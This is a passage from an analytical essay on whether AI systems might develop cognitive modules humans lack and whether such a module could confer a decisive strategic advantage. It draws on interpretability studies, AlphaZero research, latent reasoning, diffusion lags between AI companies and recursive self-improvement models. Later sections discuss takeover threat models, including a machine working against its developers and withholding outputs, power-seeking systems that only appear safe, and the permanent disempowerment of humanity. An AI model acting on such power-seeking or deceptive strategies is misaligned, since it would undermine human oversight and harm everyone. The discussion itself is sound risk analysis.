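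Han and colleagues suggest that language models have modules because they prevent interference between different kinds of reasoning. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, a model has to work out who could have done it, who had a motive and whether the bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all of this, training that improved one kind of reasoning would tend to damage the others. One explanation for modules in the brain is that using only a few neurons for each job saves energy, but a language model gains nothing by keeping neurons inactive, which makes its modules surprising. If they do exist to prevent interference, a system that learned to solve problems people never deal with might well develop a module that people don't have.

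These modules are less distinct than they appear from the averages. Even two tasks in the same domain share fewer than a quarter of their top neurons. When the top 5% of neurons were compared instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across them, though some of this drop in the ratio is inevitable because larger sets are bound to overlap more. For social reasoning, the difference in the ablation results was small enough to be due to chance.

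Besides removing a component, the ablation gave the model misleading information, because the replacement activity came from a problem with a different answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity, one model lost 8.0 points in formal reasoning, rather than 32.9. The smaller figure is a better guide to how much the model would lose without those neurons.

### Why the search could not find an alien module

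All 46 tasks are things that people do, and Han and colleagues chose the domains to match networks in the human brain. The study therefore had no task that could reveal a module for something no person does. Adding such a task would have been hard, because the method needs pairs of problems whose answers the researchers already know. The sorting procedure also always produced four groups, so it could not have found a fifth.

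Most of each model also went unexamined. If each task picks out the most important 0.1% of neurons, 46 tasks can pick out at most 4.6%, leaving at least 95% that were never picked out. Most of these presumably do ordinary work, such as storing facts or making small contributions to many tasks, but some could belong to a module that nobody has thought to look for.

Han and colleagues compare the similarity between models and brains to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately because they solve the same problem. But language models learn from text written by people, whose brains already process grammar differently from motives or falling objects, so some of the similarity may come from that text rather than having arisen independently.

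Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the moment just before the model gave its answer, so an ability that depends on thousands of words of reasoning would be hard to detect. The six models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best systems are now much more capable.

The study is therefore good evidence that training can produce modules nobody designed, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any of them are the first of their kind.

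### Code without a codic cortex

The results from Han and colleagues bear on Yudkowsky's codic cortex, the proposed sense for perceiving computer code. Seven of the tasks involved code or simple algorithms, and code shared neurons with arithmetic and logic, which matches the pattern in human brains. The models did well on these tasks, so a machine evidently doesn't need a separate sense for code to be reasonably good at it.

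However, the model only had to work out what a very short program would output. One program multiplies its input by four and adds three, so an input of 4 gives 19. The other version multiplies by three instead of adding three, so the same input gives 48. You can solve both by doing the arithmetic one line at a time, so it is no surprise that the model used its arithmetic neurons.

A codic cortex would be more useful for recognising that two different-looking programs do the same job, or for noticing what else a small change would break in a large program. Researchers could test for it with the same method, perhaps by showing a model two programs that compute the Fibonacci numbers, then showing them again with one symbol changed so that their outputs differ. If the neurons that detected the difference were separate from those for arithmetic and logic, and helped with many other questions about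 code, that would be a sign that the model had something like Yudkowsky's module.

### Chess concepts that people had missed

Systems that never learned from people are a better place to look for abilities unlike those of humans. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games.

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network. Many of these concepts became detectable during training around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest. Because AlphaZero had no human examples to copy, it provides better evidence than the language models that different minds tend to find the same ideas.

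*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for ideas in AlphaZero that people had not found. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The paper compares the network's activity along AlphaZero's preferred continuation with its activity along worse ones. It then searches for patterns that involve as few neurons as possible and are stronger at each step of the preferred continuation, and treats each one as a candidate concept.

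Many candidates would have been useless or already familiar. The researchers therefore discarded concepts whose examples didn't help another AI system play similar positions better. They also discarded concepts that were no more useful for describing AlphaZero's games than for describing grandmasters' games.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero retreats the queen and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to respond. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

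Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions like this, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that they found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions, with their scores rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. One grandmaster failed to learn one of the concepts.

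With only four players, this evidence is suggestive at best, and the published version claims no more. Each percentage is consistent with a score on about a dozen positions, so the smallest improvement may be one extra correct answer. Some of the gain could also have come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style.

If the result holds up, it supports Deutsch's view that people can understand a machine's ideas once someone shows them. But the study's design made that result more likely, because the researchers had already removed every concept they couldn't teach to another system, and those may have included the ideas people would find hardest to learn.

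The concepts also seem to be new combinations of familiar ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn which ideas usually belong in which positions, while AlphaZero applies the same ideas more freely. They distinguish three possible sources of a machine's superiority: more computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack, though they group the last two together. Only a new way of reasoning would be much like a module, and we can't tell from the grandmasters' scores whether they were learning that or new knowledge.

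In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make a bolder claim about a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead at possible moves. The program is a neural network, which processes its input in a series of layers, and they conclude that the later layers represent chess in an alien way. In the early layers, they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. By the fifteenth of the 18 layers, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%.

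A simpler explanation is that the later layers have to choose a move, and the network may no longer need a record of who controls the centre once it has used that information. Failing to find a human concept doesn't show that the network has an alien one. The program also played far worse in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces begin in random positions. You would expect a deep new understanding of chess to carry over better.

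These programs show that a machine can develop useful ideas that experts had missed. But their gains are very narrow, and a grandmaster using another chess engine could compete with either program.

### Reasoning without words

A language model normally reasons by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers, uses it to choose a token, and reads that token back in before continuing. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes choosing the token as a form of compression that loses information. One token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits, although a model may use only a small part of that.

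In latent reasoning, the model skips the second step. It feeds the hidden state back in as if it were a word, repeats this several times, and produces ordinary words only for the answer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which applies the technique to chess, points out that a model reasoning this way never has to choose one word, so a single hidden state could represent several possible next steps.

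A maze with two exits at every junction has 16 possible routes after four junctions. A model that reasons in writing has to follow one route at a time, going back to try another when it reaches a dead end. With latent reasoning, it might be able to track two routes, then four, then eight, dropping the bad ones as it goes.

The technique does seem to help with problems of this kind. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that it can outperform written reasoning on tasks that reward backtracking or exploring many options. The reason is less clear. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the advantage to hidden states holding several lines of reasoning at once. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) treats this only as a hypothesis, which seems wiser. A hidden state that fits several routes might mean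 that the model is searching all of them, or just that it is uncertain which to take. The additional numbers in a hidden state also leave more room for noise and misleading patterns.

The main training methods make it less likely that these hidden states contain an entirely new kind of thought. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two of them. COCONUT gradually replaces parts of written reasoning with hidden states, and CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into hidden states. Both start with reasoning in words and are designed to make it more efficient. Training that rewarded only correct answers, with no written examples to imitate, would be more likely to produce something unfamiliar.

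People can also reason without words, as the men with severe aphasia did when they solved problems with brackets. So latent reasoning may give machines something that human brains already have. Tracking dozens of exact possibilities at once would exceed human ability, but an ordinary computer program that anyone can use can search a maze that way.

Exchanging hidden states is further from anything people can do. One copy of a model could in principle pass its hidden state to another without putting it into words. Researchers have begun to experiment with such exchanges, an early form of the direct sharing of thoughts that Sotala proposed.

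Models could exchange hidden states about any subject, so the possible gain is broad, but much of it may be in speed. If a hidden state holds only what a few paragraphs could express, exchanging it would save time without giving the models any thought they couldn't have written down. To show a larger gain, researchers would need problems that two models can solve by exchanging hidden states but can't solve by writing to each other, even with unlimited time.

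### Learned step-by-step reasoning

If a machine had acquired something as useful as language, we might expect a jump in its overall performance. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its 2026 table of record-setting models, the two largest increases came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. o1-preview raised the record from 130.0 to 135.9, and o1 later raised it from 136.6 to 142.7.

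Engineers train a reasoning model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model writes out a long attempt at each problem, and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. With enough practice, models learn to split a problem into parts, check their work and abandon an approach that isn't working.

Step-by-step reasoning is the best candidate so far for a new module of broad value. The gain from it showed up in an index that covers many tests. Like language, this kind of reasoning can combine simple steps into arguments of almost any length, and other models and people can check and extend the written result.

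The size of the steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that waits longer between releases will produce larger steps. If OpenAI had published an intermediate version, the table would show two smaller steps instead of one. A point on the index also has no natural size that we could compare with the value of language.

Computing power is a more serious problem. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so it does far more computation than an older model that answers at once, whereas Bostrom's unrealised talents are supposed to need no extra computing power. A fair comparison would give the older model the same amount of computation, perhaps by having it make many attempts and choosing the most common answer. Any remaining advantage would come from how the reasoning model reasons.

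Training may also have drawn out an existing ability, since even older models often did better when they wrote out their reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* cites experiments in which strengthening a few reasoning-related features inside a model improved its answers without any written reasoning. In larger models, the gain came close to that from written reasoning. The paper also cites evidence that models can work out intermediate steps without writing them. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower may represent France internally before it answers "Paris".

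This makes the change look more like learning to write out the steps of one's reasoning than like gaining a new module, but it doesn't rule one out. Our ancestors presumably had most of the abilities that language relies on before they had language, and learning to coordinate existing abilities could be as valuable as gaining a new one.

People already reason step by step, so the ability was new only to machines, as were the modules that Han and colleagues found. Machines could still overtake people by reasoning this way faster and more reliably, and reasoning models have improved greatly since o1. That advantage would be closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a talent that no human has.

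The physicist Chae (2026) expects a more abrupt change in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*. He compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of symbolic language and models it as a phase transition, a sudden change of state like water freezing. In his equations, a disturbance to most systems either fades quickly or grows out of control. A superintelligent system would have many patterns of activity that fade very slowly, while its overall level of activity stayed stable. His test for superintelligence is whether these slow patterns remain a substantial share of all patterns as the system grows.

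Chae tests this idea only on simulations of his own equations. The test would be more persuasive if he had measured the same thing in GPT-2 and in a modern reasoning model. His definition of superintelligence also leaves out performance, so a system could meet it without being able to do anything useful.

### A component outside the model

A new component can be outside the neural network. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them. The system consists of a model and a harness, which is the software that shows the model what has happened and passes on its actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own tools for context management.

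A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. In a long game, someone or something has to decide which earlier events to keep, summarise or drop. A player who forgot what she had already tried would have trouble working out the rules, however intelligent she was.

This is quite close to the kind of experiment that would make Bostrom's question testable, since the model stayed the same and only the surrounding software changed. It shows that adding one component can make a very large difference. (The two set-ups may also have used different amounts of computation, which a proper experiment would have to rule out.)

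But this result comes from one test, and people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 without special tools. The added component brought the machine up to a human standard but not beyond it. People also manage their memory with notebooks, diaries and filing systems, so better context management seems likely to help with many long tasks.

OpenAI's engineers designed these tools for the model. A model would have something closer to Sotala's module for making modules if it could detect that its memory was limiting its performance, then design and install a remedy. It could then apply the same skill to its next weakness, which people might also have.

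## Whether such a module would give decisive power

Suppose that a machine does gain a module worth as much as language. Its holder, which might be the machine itself or the company that controls it, would not automatically have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The lead would also have to last long enough for the holder to use it. That seems to require three things:

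- Rivals lack the module and can't soon copy it.
- The module pays off before they catch up.
- Rivals can't get the same benefit by using what the module produces.

The lead must last long enough for the holder to turn the module into control of land, factories and armies. A one-month lead is plenty if that takes a week, but not if it takes ten years, because a rival can spend most of that time copying the module. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it had few bombs for much of that time and came nowhere near ruling the world before the Soviet Union tested one of its own.

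### How language met the conditions

Other apes could not copy language, because they would have had to evolve the same abilities. They also couldn't make much use of what humans produced with it. Chimpanzees sometimes raid farmers' crops, but they don't learn how to farm by doing so.

The benefits of language came extremely slowly. Nobody knows when people first had full language, and estimates range from about 50,000 years ago to more than 500,000. Every human population has the capacity for it, and the ancestors of some of today's populations probably separated well over 100,000 years ago, so the capacity is probably at least that old. Farming began roughly 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. If people had full language 100,000 years ago, they had it for about 90,000 years before anyone farmed. Even if they first had it only 50,000 years ago, the gap was nearly 40,000 years.

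Some benefits of language may have come sooner. Many large animals died out after people reached new continents, though researchers disagree about how much hunting or climate was to blame. But the delay didn't change the outcome for apes, because they couldn't have caught up however long they had.

Language gave no group of people a similar advantage over other people, because all of them had it. Societies that conquered others relied on things that only some societies had, such as guns, ocean-going ships and large states, and other societies often copied these within a few generations. The Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, may have been the closest to human rivals without full language, but researchers disagree about how well they could speak.

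Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A module would have to help with tasks that bring power over others, though it might not need to be as broad as language. A module for breaking into computers would be no help with chemistry or music, but it could let its holder disable a rival's laboratories and weapons.

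### How quickly AI advances spread

AI companies can copy one another far faster than apes could evolve. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

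The best open model was 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers who run open models through outside companies may get a degraded version, which would exaggerate the gap. AI companies also don't always release their best systems, and outsiders can't measure the lead those unreleased systems give them.

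The top position on the index has changed often. GPT-4 held it for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they typically kept it for about seven weeks. This doesn't mean a rival company caught up every seven weeks, because some models replaced others from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini, and some leads ended with differences too small to be significant.

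Learned step-by-step reasoning is more informative, because it is the best candidate so far for a new module of broad value. o1 scored 142.7 when OpenAI released it in December 2024. Ten weeks later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another reasoning model, which scored 142.0 in Epoch AI's comparison. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model that scored 142.2, so anyone could download roughly the same level of ability after little more than five months. (By then OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.)

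Reasoning may have been unusually easy to copy, because the basic recipe is simple and OpenAI's release showed everyone that it worked. A company that kept a new module secret would not alert its rivals. If the module had emerged during training and nobody understood it, even an employee who changed jobs couldn't explain how to build one. But rivals could still steal the model's weights, or train a similar system and get a similar module without knowing about the first. AlphaZero rediscovered many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, so separate discovery is plausible.

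### Using what someone else's module produces

People who lacked the module could still benefit from it if they could use its products. A patient can take a drug without knowing how a machine designed it, and an engineer can build a bridge from plans she could never have drawn. If a company sold access to its machine, much of the benefit would go to its customers, who might include the company's rivals.

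Selling access to the machine can also help rivals copy it through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions distillation as a way that Chinese and open-model companies might try to compete with the leaders. A model trained this way may learn the better model's methods as well as its answers, though nobody knows whether a new module would be as easy to copy.

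The holder could avoid this by keeping everything the module produced, but secrecy is expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better systems bring in money that pays for the chips and data needed to make still better systems. A company that sold nothing would have to rely on investors or on a less visible source of income, such as trading shares.

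Some products are also useful only to the holder. Unlike a cure for malaria, which is just as good if everyone has it, a plan for defeating a competitor is worth little once the competitor has read it. A module for strategy could therefore give a more lasting advantage than a module for medicine, even if the medical one did more good. If the holder were a machine working against its developers, it might give people only the products that suited its plans.

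### Why the payoff could come too fast to match

The benefits of language came slowly, partly because its first speakers inherited little knowledge and took many generations to multiply. A machine would have neither problem, since it would start with recorded human knowledge and its developers could copy it at will.

A rival that copied the module four months later would gain the same advantages, so the outcome depends on how much the leader could do in those four months. If both developers' systems improved at the same steady rate, the rival would always be four months behind.

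| Time for the systems' ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | More than 100,000 times |

The rival takes no longer to copy in the last row than in the first. A lag that hardly matters now could become decisive if progress sped up enough. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

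AI systems that do AI research are the most likely cause of such a speed-up, and they have already begun to help. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In another Anthropic comparison, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025.

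Companies may overstate their own progress, and more lines of code don't always mean better research. Outside evidence is rarer, but Epoch AI found signs of the same trend among people working on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They merged code that represented a very high level of effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

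Diminishing returns could still prevent an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers acknowledged. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In their model, research effort makes training methods more efficient, more efficient methods make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the whole loop. Improvements get larger with each pass through the loop if this product is above 1, and shrink until they die away if it is below 1.

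Cunningham and colleagues put the first elasticity at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. They put the second at about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the methods adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The third must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

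They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the threshold of 15%, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

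Even 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Research also needs chips for experiments, so doubling an engineer's speed doesn't double the speed of research.

A loop below the threshold can still magnify the effect of a new module. At 9% a point, the strength of the loop is about 0.6. If a module added 10 points directly, the improvements that followed would add about 6, then 3.6, then a little over 2, for an eventual total of 25. That would be a large gain, but any progress beyond it would depend on more people and chips.

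The 9% is an average over a period when the figure was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues think that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that research could cross the threshold before anyone saw it speed up. Its measure, loop strength, resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when each infected person infects more than one other. If a 10-point improvement led to a series of others, the fifth of these would be 7.7 points with a loop strength of 0.95 and 12.8 points with a strength of 1.05. With measurements this uncertain, researchers would struggle to tell the two apart until much later.

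A new module could also change the strength of the loop directly. The 9% is an average of past gains from systems that, as far as anyone knows, had no module worth as much as language. It therefore can't rule out that such a module, if it were especially useful for AI research, might take the figure past 15% in a single step.

But even a brilliant researcher has to wait for results. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other work. Amdahl's law applies to research too, since the steps that AI can't speed up will eventually limit its speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic is already limited mainly by the time people need to review the code.

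The length of each round of improvement matters too. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into two years. But if every round took at least a month, at most 24 would fit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of a round rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Such growth might still be fast enough to leave a rival behind.

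In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The evidence suggests a four-month lead would probably not be decisive at the current rate of progress, but that rate could change, for example because of a new module.

### Danger without a single winner

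No person or country has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of humanity, but the survival of gorillas still came to depend on humans. This happened without a single human leader, and while humans were often at war with one another.

Carlsmith's argument has a similar structure. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems will probably be very useful, so people will have strong incentives to build them. But systems that never seek power in unintended ways may be much harder to build than ones that merely seem safe enough to use. If people use systems that only seem safe, some of those systems may seek power because it helps them achieve their goals, and together they could permanently disempower humanity.

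None of these steps requires a single dominant system or a sudden jump in ability. Carlsmith counts the effects of all the systems together, so they could belong to many companies, and no one system would have to defeat the others. The systems also wouldn't need a talent that no human has, since being better than people at familiar tasks could be enough. A new module would be one way for a machine to reach that level.

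Any of these steps could fail. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith stresses that people can shape the machines they build. Systems with conflicting goals might also keep one another in check, as rival countries sometimes do. In 2021 he put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%, though he called his estimate highly unstable.

If he is right about the structure of the risk, the speed at which companies copy one another offers less protection than it seems to. Rapid copying makes it less likely that one company or machine will dominate the rest, but it would also put the module in more machines while people still lacked it.
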